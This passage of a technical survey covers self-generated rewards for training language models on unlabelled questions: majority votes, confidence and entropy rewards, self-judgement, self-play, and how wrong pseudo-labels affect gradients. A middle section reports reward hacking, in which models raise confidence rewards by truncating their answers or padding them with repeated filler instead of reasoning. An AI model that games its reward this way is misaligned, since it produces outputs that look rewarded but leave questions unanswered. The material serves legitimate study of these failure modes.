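In the eight-answer TTRL example above, EMPO gives a reward of 3/8 to each rollout that answered 204, 2/8 to each that answered 113, and 1/8 to each of the three stray answers. The average is 0.25, so the advantages before normalization are +0.125, 0 and −0.125. A majority vote penalizes 113 as much as the stray answers. EMPO neither rewards nor penalizes it in this example, which does less harm if 113 is right.

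The EMPO paper warns that the model could earn a high reward by settling on a confident wrong answer in the largest cluster without careful reasoning. As a safeguard, EMPO discards questions whose semantic entropy is above one threshold or below another, which removes those on which the rollouts vary widely or hardly differ. This filter can't detect a question on which five of eight rollouts make the same mistake.

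### Comparison with correct answers

Unlike RENT, Intuitor and EMPO belong to ordinary training on a large set of unlabelled questions, with separate test questions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, ran that kind of experiment with several rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH collection and tested it elsewhere, with these accuracies in percent:

| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
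|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| Token entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 | 15.6 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |

On MATH-500, AMC and AIME, each self-generated reward produced 73% to 90% of the gain from using correct answers as the reward, and the choice among them mattered little. Much of the gain on GSM8K probably came from better formatting or learning to stop, because a model that solves 72% of competition problems should not fail 72% of grade-school ones due to poor arithmetic.

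Rewards that lead to similar final scores can still push the weights in different directions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, scored identical responses with different rewards and compared each resulting update with the update from correct answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, corrected for sampling noise; a cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training, the cosine was 0.997 for the majority vote and 0.902 for Intuitor's reward.

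Response length caused part of Intuitor's shortfall, and correcting for it raised the cosine to 0.969. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the corrected cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to the confidence reward favouring confident answers on every question, which makes its errors share a direction and add up over a batch. They also note that their data cannot separate the effect of the Llama family from that of instruction tuning.

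### One formula for the rewards

He and colleagues show that all these rewards, and the majority vote, are versions of one quantity. The cross-entropy $H(q, p) = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$ measures how badly distribution $p$ predicts draws from distribution $q$. Their general reward is

$$r(x, y) = \psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q_i, \pi_i)\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model's distribution and $q_i$ is an *anchor*, a fixed reference. The index $i$ runs over the tokens of a response, or takes a single value when the distribution is over whole answers. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 or −1, and $\psi$ is an increasing function.

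| Reward | Anchor $q$ | Model distribution | $\sigma$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (RENT) | The model's own distribution | Next token | −1 | None |
| Average log-probability | All probability on the token drawn | Next token | −1 | None |
| Raw probability | All probability on the token drawn | Next token | −1 | Exponential of the sum |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Uniform | Next token | +1 | None |
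| Cluster share (EMPO) | All probability on the rollout's answer | Answers | −1 | Exponential |
| Majority vote | All probability on the rollout's answer | Answers, sharpened | −1 | Exponential |

Self-certainty also subtracts the constant $\log|V|$, which has no effect on training. For EMPO, the cross-entropy is $-\log \pi(a \mid x)$, where $a$ is the rollout's answer. Negating and exponentiating this gives $\pi(a \mid x)$, which the cluster share estimates.

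He and colleagues get from the model's confidence to the vote's reward by replacing each answer's probability $\pi(a)$ with a value proportional to $\exp(\pi(a)/\tau)$ and letting $\tau$ shrink towards 0. In the eight-answer example, 204 starts at 37.5% and rises to 91% at $\tau = 0.05$. In the limit it reaches 100% and every other answer gets 0, which matches the vote's reward if there are enough rollouts for the vote to find the most probable answer.

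None of these formulas uses the correct answer. Each one rewards concentrated probability, so training on it raises the probability of what the model already favours. He and colleagues sketch a proof of this for the rewards with $\sigma = -1$, assuming that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. They say the sketch needs further technical conditions and self-certainty needs a separate analysis. For the vote alone, they give a full theorem, in which the first majority answer takes all the probability as long as it stays in the lead.

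The assumption can fail when responses differ in length. A response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of 0.107. One of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of 0.006. Total probability therefore favours the short response, but average log-probability per token favours the long one (−0.05 against −0.22).

### Outputs that exploit a confidence reward

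Length is also the easiest way to raise these rewards without solving the problem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five different rewards, tuning the settings for each. In long enough runs, all five lowered accuracy, but the bad outputs differed by reward.

When the reward was the raw probability of the response, responses became very short. This reward is a product of token probabilities, so each extra token multiplies it by at most 1. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. A model can therefore increase its reward far more by skipping the derivation than by getting it right.

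He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce this bias. But the average log-probability was another of their five rewards, and both it and token entropy led to the opposite fault, with the model padding its responses with repeated text. Once a phrase has repeated several times, the model can predict its next token almost perfectly, so each further repetition adds tokens with almost no entropy and improves the average.

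Suppose the 100-token rollout that earned −0.28 also included 900 filler tokens with an entropy of 0.001 each. Its reward would rise to −0.03 with no change to the reasoning. If the filler reached the length limit (7,168 tokens in these experiments) before the model stated an answer, the response would also leave the question unanswered.

Prabhudesai and colleagues present two sample responses from RENT, both with coherent derivations, and conclude that the model is not exploiting the reward. Two samples are weak evidence for this conclusion, and they also warn that overconfidence could make the method fail catastrophically.

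The evidence on self-certainty is mixed. Like entropy, it is an average over tokens, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues list both among the rewards that a model can raise by repeating strings. In experiments by He and colleagues, however, self-certainty and the majority vote degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data. Self-certainty was also the least sensitive to batch size and the number of rollouts, but it improved accuracy less than the other rewards did.

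EMPO's reward does not use token probabilities, so filler does not increase it unless the filler changes which cluster a response falls into. As with the vote, the easiest way to get a high reward is to give the same answer in every rollout.

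## Self-judgement and self-play as the reward

Voting uses only the final answers, and a confidence reward uses only token probabilities, so neither assesses the reasoning. In *self-judgement*, the model reads its own responses and judges which are correct. In *self-play*, it answers questions and also takes on a second role, such as writing or rewording them.

*LongZero* (2026) sorts these training methods by whether they remove only the correct answers or the human-written questions as well. The risk of confident errors depends more on what judges the answers. The model judges them in six of the seven methods below, and a program does so in Absolute Zero. Four of the seven train the model before deployment, but they are relevant here because they repeat the same loop, in which the model trains on what it produced in the previous round.

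### A model that grades its own responses

Training a model on its own grades is an older idea than TTRL. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues started with a model trained on human-written responses and human ratings. In each round, the model wrote several responses to an instruction and scored each out of five using a written rubric. Preference training then made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, and the updated model did the grading in the next round.

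The judge scored a single response to each instruction and was given human labels only at the start. Over three rounds, the responses improved and the judge's scores agreed more closely with human rankings. This was ordinary training on open-ended instructions, which have no final answer to vote on.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, ICML 2026) brought self-judgement to inference time with Self-Reflective TTRL (SR-TTRL). It reports that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, so a majority vote rewards the wrong ones. SR-TTRL groups the rollouts by final answer, picks one representative from each group and shortens it to its main reasoning steps. The model then compares these summaries and selects the most plausible one, whose answer becomes the pseudo-label in place of the majority answer.

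In the eight-answer TTRL example, the judge would compare five candidates. The answers 204 and 809 each enter the pool once, although three rollouts gave 204 and only one gave 809. Because the judge's choice overrides the vote, a rare answer can win whether it is correct or wrong. A summary may also leave out the line that contains the mistake.

On AIME 2024, SR-TTRL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-8B from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than standard TTRL. Wu and colleagues also report that it produces better pseudo-labels than majority voting.

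### CoVerRL's generator and verifier

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train the judge as well. One model alternates between a generator, which solves problems, and a verifier, which checks the solutions. For each question, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. The generator samples 32 rollouts, and a vote picks a provisional pseudo-label.
2. The verifier checks up to eight of the rollouts that reached the majority answer and gives a verdict on each.
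3. If half or more of the verdicts are negative, the algorithm discards the question.
4. Otherwise, the verifier also checks a solution with the rarest answer, as many times as it checked the majority answer.
5. Wherever the verifier finds an error, the generator writes six revised solutions.
6. GRPO updates the weights on 16 of the 32 rollouts and on all the verdicts and revisions.

The reward is the same for every kind of output:

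$$r = r_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[o = \hat o]$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is a format reward of 0 or 1, and the second term is 1 if the output $o$ matches its target $\hat o$. For a solution or a revision, the target is the majority answer. For a verdict, the target is "correct" when judging the majority answer and "incorrect" when judging the rarest answer.

The verifier receives the question and the full written solution, but not the vote count. It is instructed to check every step and point out any wrong one, but its training labels come entirely from the vote.

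Pan and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training set, so CoVerRL as published is a training-time method. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA. For the last column, the model checks its first answer and revises it if the check fails.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
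| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

CoVerRL's headline gains over TTRL, 4.7 to 5.9 points, include the second attempt. On first answers alone, they are 2.7 to 3.8 points. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) later used CoVerRL as a test-time baseline for their own method on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average lead over TTRL was 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. The verifier added less for models that were stronger after TTRL.

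The verifier improved as Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained. The share of wrong pseudo-labels it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it still discarded only about 5% of the right ones. If 70 of 100 majority answers were right, a filter with those final rates would keep about 67 right answers and 15 wrong ones, raising label accuracy from 70% to about 82%. In the actual run, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, while TTRL's stayed around 70%. The trained verifiers also got better at judging other models' responses. On RewardBench, which tests how well a judge tells good responses from bad ones, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 58.6 to 70.0.

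The improvement comes from training the verifier. When Pan and colleagues left it out of training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 64.6% on MATH-500, slightly below plain TTRL's 65.1%, and revising its answers did not improve its score.

The verifier can also come to reject almost every solution. This happened with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method for verifying and revising answers, which did not balance the two kinds of verdict. Accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They explain that solutions reaching the majority answer resemble one another while wrong ones vary a lot, so an unbalanced training set teaches the verifier to recognize only errors. Step 4 therefore uses equal numbers of the two verdicts.

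In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with extended reasoning turned off. Within 100 training steps, its outputs shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than a verdict, and it became much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Agreement across rephrased questions

Self-judgement adds a second opinion on the same solution. Another approach changes the question and looks for answers that survive the change. *Self-Harmony* (2025) uses one model as a solver and as a "reframer" that rewords each question. It scores an answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies under the two wordings:

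$$s(a) = \frac{2\, p(a)\, p'(a)}{p(a) + p'(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of rollouts that give answer $a$ to the original question, and $p'(a)$ is the share that give it to the reworded question. Suppose one answer gets 70% of the votes on the original question and 10% on the reworded one, while a second answer gets 30% and 40%. Pooling the votes equally would favour the first answer, 40% to 35%. The harmonic mean is 0.18 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so the second becomes the pseudo-label.

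Such a score can expose an answer that depends on a particular wording, but a misconception about the mathematics will usually survive rewording. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to voting methods and their self-play variants. On hard problems, the answers remain widely scattered even after heavy sampling, but these methods still have to choose one to reward.

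Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS* (Test-Time Variational Synthesis), use rewording to create more training questions. TTVS, like Self-Harmony, runs during inference. The model samples 32 rollouts for each test question and takes the majority answer. If the vote share is between 12.5% and 87.5%, the model writes several new versions of the question that should have the same answer. The algorithm then trains in two modes. In the first, every version has its own vote and its own GRPO update. In the second, the algorithm draws an equal number of rollouts from each version and takes one vote over the mixed set $\mathcal{O}$:

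$$y^*_{\text{mix}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = y^*_{\text{mix}}]$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$. A rollout earns its reward when $a_i$ matches the winning answer across all versions, regardless of which version the rollout answered.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B scored 90.3% on MATH-500 with TTVS, compared with 85.0% with TTRL and 64.0% before training. On AIME 2024, it scored 36.7% with TTVS, 26.7% with TTRL and 10.0% before training. The AIME lead over TTRL is three problems out of 30. The first mode alone reached 88.4% on MATH-500 and the pooled vote alone reached 86.4%, so most of the advantage came from practising on more wordings rather than from requiring them to agree.

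The prompt that asks for a new version of a question also contains the majority answer, so a wrong majority answer can lead the model to change the question. Suppose the original asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. The right answer is 72 km/h, but the majority answer is 90. When asked to write an equivalent problem with the answer 90, the model might write one in which the train takes 2 hours. Rollouts for that version would correctly give 90, and the pooled vote would count them in favour of 90 for the original question. Bai and colleagues filter new versions by length, which doesn't check whether the two questions are equivalent.

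### R-Zero's challenger and solver

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no human-written questions. It makes two copies of one base model, a *challenger* that writes mathematics problems and a *solver* that answers them, and trains each in turn while the other stays fixed.

First, the challenger learns to write problems that divide the solver. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and $\hat p$ is the vote share of its majority answer. The challenger's reward for problem $x_i$ is

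$$r_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C_k|}{B}\right)$$

The last fraction penalizes repetition. It is the share of the batch of $B$ problems that falls in the same cluster $C_k$ of similarly worded problems. Before that penalty, a problem earns 1 if five of ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree. Problems in the wrong format earn 0.

The challenger then writes 8,000 problems. The algorithm keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and uses the most common answer as the pseudo-label. The solver trains on these problems with the same 0-or-1 reward as in TTRL, and the cycle starts again. This training happens before deployment, but the solver still learns from labels it produced itself.

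The formula rewards disagreement whatever its cause, and an ambiguous problem may divide the solver's answers as evenly as a hard one. Huang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement often means an ill-posed problem or an unreliable label, and they use the filter to guard against these. Removing it cut the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning.

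After three iterations, Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from about 42.6% to between 49% and 50% (the paper's text and main table give slightly different averages). Training on questions from a challenger that had not been trained raised it to 45.0%, so roughly a third of the gain came without adversarial question-writing.

Meanwhile, Huang, Yu and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each iteration and checked the pseudo-labels against GPT-4o's answers. The share that were correct fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a second check against Google's Gemini, the figures were lower and fell further. That check also covered a variant in which one set of weights plays both roles. The scores are average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

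| Iteration | Correct labels, two models | Score, two models | Correct labels, shared weights | Score, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

Both references are models that can make mistakes, and the two series differ by 8 to 14 points, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single figure. Part of the decline comes from harder questions, since the same solver, saved after the first iteration, scored 59%, 53% and 47% on the three successive question sets in the GPT-4o check.

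Benchmark accuracy kept rising for three iterations while the labels got worse, then dropped in the fourth. The label accuracy at which performance began to decline differed between models. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first iteration, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, but the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline, and suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes the model's outputs less varied or amplifies its biases.

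### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model propose programming tasks and solve them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check the answers. Each task has a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the task and has to supply the output, an input that would produce the given output, or a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

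The interpreter first checks the proposal. The program must run without errors, avoid certain packages that could damage the system, and return the same output when run twice. The model then tries to solve the task several times, and $\bar r$ is its success rate. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

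In training, a well-formatted wrong answer actually scores −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.

A program that reverses a list and removes the first item of the result returns [2, 1] for the input [1, 2, 3]. If all eight rollouts predict [3, 2], a majority vote would reward them all, but here none earns the solver's reward. If the task is instead to find an input for which the program returns [2, 1], both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 99] pass, because the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input. A vote would reward only the more common of the two.

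The proposer can also earn a high reward for harder tasks than in R-Zero. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, because the interpreter confirms the one success. In R-Zero, an answer that appears once in ten attempts is probably noise.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, also before deployment, starting from a single program that returns its input. Average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, though this training used only programs.

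Absolute Zero trains on correct labels, but it scored lower than R-Zero on mathematics in a comparison by Huang, Yu and colleagues. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 46.4% after Absolute Zero and 49.9% after R-Zero, whose challenger writes mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 52.7% and 53.7%, respectively. The researchers stopped R-Zero after three iterations, before its decline.

The methods can now be sorted by the source of the verdict and the time of training:

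| Method | Questions | Source of the verdict | Training takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Instructions | The model's own scores | Before deployment |
| SR-TTRL | Test questions | The model's choice among its solutions | During inference |
| CoVerRL | Training set | The model's vote, then its own check | Before deployment |
| Self-Harmony | Test questions, reworded | The model's answers to both wordings | During inference |
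| TTVS | Test questions, reworded | The model's vote | During inference |
| R-Zero | Written by the challenger | The solver's vote | Before deployment |
| Absolute Zero | Written by the model | The Python interpreter | Before deployment |

### Errors that judge and generator share

A judge helps only when it detects an error the generator made. If the same model plays both roles, a gap in its knowledge affects both. Pan and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models without special training cannot reliably detect errors in their own reasoning.

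One of their sample transcripts shows how this happens. The problem asks for the angle between two lines, the second of which satisfies $6x = -y = -4z$. The generator sets these expressions equal to $t$ and writes $z = t/4$ instead of $z = -t/4$. This error gives an angle of about 114° instead of the correct 90°, but the generator answers 120°. The verifier repeats the sign error, gets the same cosine and rejects the solution only because 120° does not match it. Had the generator answered 114°, the verifier would probably have accepted it.

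The verifier's training can reinforce such errors. Suppose the majority answer is wrong, but five of the verifier's eight verdicts accept it. The question passes the filter, and the target verdict is "correct". The five mistaken verdicts get a normalized advantage of +0.77 and the three accurate ones get −1.29, so the update makes the verifier less likely to catch this error. On a hard question, the rarest answer may be the right one, and the verifier then also learns to reject it.

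CoVerRL's results suggest that the verifier is weakest on the hardest questions. After training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's first answers to AIME 2024 problems were correct 9.8% of the time, and its verdicts were right 48.9% of the time. If both figures refer to the same answers, the verifier accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones, and it would have been right about 90% of the time if it had rejected every answer.

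Giving the problem-setter and the solver separate weights helps to some extent. In R-Zero, labels were more accurate at every iteration with two models than with one shared model, and Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared model's overconfidence. But the two models start as copies of one base model, and the solver still grades itself by a vote among its own answers, so the labels became less accurate in the two-model version too.

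Another remedy is to bring back some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as "ungrounded" and Absolute Zero as "grounded", and proposes R-Few. R-Few keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems of medium difficulty into the solver's training. Absolute Zero's interpreter removes the shared error for tasks where a program can check the answer, and other methods extend this to tool verification and formal proof checking.

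## Why training on wrong votes can still improve a model

When Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first majority votes were right on only 11 of the 30 questions (37%). Later in the run, the figure rarely exceeded 50%. For most of the run, at least half of the pseudo-labels the model trained on were therefore wrong, yet pass@1 roughly tripled.

Zuo and colleagues explain why training on wrong votes can still help by distinguishing two measures. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that get the same reward they would have gotten with the correct answer as the label. At the start of the AIME run, label accuracy was 37% but reward accuracy was 92%, and reward accuracy stayed above 75% throughout.

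### The lucky hit

A rollout gets a reward of 0 whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label. If the pseudo-label is 113 and the correct answer is 204, a rollout that answers 540 still gets the correct reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

When the vote is wrong, only two groups of rollouts get the wrong reward. Those that gave the majority answer earn 1 instead of 0, and those that gave the correct answer earn 0 instead of 1. If $m$ is the vote share of the majority answer and $c$ is the share of rollouts with the correct answer, then

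$$\text{reward accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the vote is right} \\ 1 - m - c & \text{if the vote is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 10 of 64 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the correct one, and the other 50 give 50 different wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer, but 50 of the 64 rewards are right, so reward accuracy is 78%.

Reward accuracy is therefore high when wrong answers scatter. Before training, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's responses on AIME 2024. The two published accuracies are consistent with this. If rewards were perfect on 37% of the questions, an overall reward accuracy of 92% means they were about 87% accurate on the rest, so $m + c$ averaged about 13% there.

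### Why reward accuracy flatters the method

On a question with a wrong vote, the model learns very little from the rollouts that correctly receive a reward of 0. In the example above, only 4 of the 64 rollouts should get a 1, so giving every rollout a 0 would be right 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the vote. But every rollout would then have an advantage of zero, and the weights would not change.

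GRPO also gives the few rewarded rollouts much more weight than the rest. If the algorithm trains on all 64 rollouts, each of the 10 with the wrong majority answer gets an advantage of +2.32, and each of the other 54 gets −0.43. When rollouts are weighted by the size of their advantage instead of counted equally, only 46% of the training signal is right. The update makes only the wrong majority answer more likely, and it penalizes the four correct rollouts as much as the scattered errors.

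In the toy policy from the earlier eight-answer example, one update raises the probability of the wrong majority answer from 15.6% to 21.2% and lowers the probability of the correct answer from 6.3% to 5.7%.

Zuo and colleagues argue that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and so more of its answers correctly receive a reward of zero. This follows from the formula, but those zeros don't help a model that has almost no correct answers to reinforce, such as Mistral-Nemo on AIME 2024.

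The effect of wrong votes also depends on how the errors are spread. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) contrasts scattered errors, which preserve part of the signal, with concentrated ones, where a systematic mistake gets more votes than the correct derivation. When 40 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 14 give the right one and 10 are scattered across other answers, reward accuracy falls to 16%.

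The lucky hit explains why a wrong vote does less damage than expected, but not why the model improves. When the vote on a question is wrong, the update from that question favours the wrong answer, so any gain on it has to come from training on other questions.

### Adding up the errors in a batch

All questions share one set of weights, and the algorithm sums the updates from a batch of questions before applying them. Wilson, Huang and Huang therefore argue that a self-generated reward should be judged over the whole batch rather than on each question separately.

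They support this with a measurement on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In a batch of 64 or more questions, most of the change in the output on any one question therefore comes from the other questions' gradients. A question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change on two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128, and for 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a batch of 64.

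Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the batch update that the correct answers would produce and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one that the majority vote produces from the same rollouts. The two differ only because of questions with a wrong vote. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The *shrinkage* $\beta$ is the fraction of the correct update that is missing from the vote's update. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{true}}$, and the ratio of its length to that of $G_{\text{true}}$, $R_\perp$, is the *misdirection*. Shrinkage works like a smaller learning rate, so it mostly slows training, while misdirection moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to the correct update.

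The size of the misdirection depends on how the errors add up. If 100 vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 10. If they all point the same way, it has a length of 100. In general, the sum of $B$ unrelated vectors grows as $\sqrt{B}$ and the sum of vectors with a shared direction eventually grows as $B$. Errors that are specific to each question therefore fall behind a correct signal that the questions share. Wilson and colleagues prove that

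$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction with a wrong vote. One question's error has typical length $s_e$, and its correct gradient has typical length $s_g$. The errors of two questions have average alignment $\rho_e$, and their correct gradients have average alignment $\rho_g$, where 0 means no shared direction.

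Suppose half of the votes are wrong, the errors are as long as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors share no direction, $R_\perp$ is 0.66 for a batch of 8 questions and 0.29 for a batch of 256, and it keeps falling towards 0 as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the correct gradients, $R_\perp$ is 0.68 for 8 questions and 0.54 for 256, and it never falls below 0.5 at any batch size.

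A large batch can therefore compensate for many wrong votes, but only if the mistakes are unrelated. A model that counts ordered arrangements whenever a problem asks for unordered ones would not meet this condition, because it would repeat the same mistake on many questions.

### Measurements on five models

To check the condition, Wilson and colleagues took problems from DeepScaleR, a set of 29,000 mathematics problems, and sampled 16 responses to each. They stored a compressed gradient for each response so they could compute the update for any reward as a weighted sum of these gradients.

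Updates computed from correct answers differ if they come from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves. They compared the correct-answer update on one half with the correct-answer update on the other, and then with the vote's update. The last column gives the estimated cosine for an unlimited number of questions. Estimates slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

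| Model | Correct answers against correct answers | Vote against correct answers | Estimated cosine, unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The vote agreed with the correct answers almost as well as the correct answers agreed with themselves, and every 95% interval in the last column includes 1. The intervals for the Llama models are wide, roughly 0.92 to 1.07, so a modest difference there could have gone unnoticed.

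The errors also had almost no shared direction across questions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between two questions' correct gradients was 0.022 where the vote was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The average cosine between two questions' errors was 0.0004 where the vote was right and 0.0002 where it was wrong, about the same as with a purely random reward.

Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on which the vote was wrong. On 82% of them, the batch update based on the votes still increased the expected reward under the correct answer. They estimated this to first order from gradients, without updating the model and sampling again. Almost all of the improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which contributed +0.075 to the cosine between the batch update and the question's correct gradient, compared with +0.074 when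 the whole batch used correct answers. The question's own mislabelled gradient contributed +0.007.

That last number is positive even though the label was wrong. One possible reason is that a third of this model's responses had no readable answer at the start of training, and both rewards give those responses 0. Part of the direction that questions share may therefore come from learning to finish with a readable answer, which is useful but doesn't make the model better at mathematics. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how large that part is.

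Their comparison also leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, where only the vote can produce an update. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. When Wilson and colleagues put those questions back, the estimated cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

### Random and systematic label errors

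Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the correct rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped a given fraction of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same fraction systematically, penalizing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the estimated cosine similarity between each corrupted update and the uncorrupted one.

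| Fraction of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If each reward flips at random with probability 0.3, a correct response gets an average reward of 0.7 and an incorrect one gets 0.3. After subtracting the group average, the expected advantages keep the same pattern at 40% of their original size. In general, random flips multiply the expected advantages by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the probability of a flip, so the expected update keeps its direction at any flip rate below one half.

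Under the length rule, every flip pushes the model toward short responses. At a 30% flip rate, the update points slightly away from the correct one.

The results show that reward accuracy is a poor guide to the direction of training. Randomly flipped rewards that are 70% accurate move the model in the right direction, while rewards that are 90% accurate but flipped by the length rule move it in a noticeably different one. For the same model, the majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, and its errors were as unsystematic as the random flips.

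Label accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful votes are for training. At step 20 of a training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with votes from the original model. The original model's votes were right on 33% of the questions, close to the current model's 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. This supports TTRL's practice of voting again in every pass.

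### Where the match with correct answers ends

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with the vote and once with correct answers. Both runs used the same 256 questions at each step. They tested both models on MATH-500, which shares almost no questions with the training set.

The untrained model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majority answers (19.7%) were right, compared with 7.3% from sampling the trained model a second time. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

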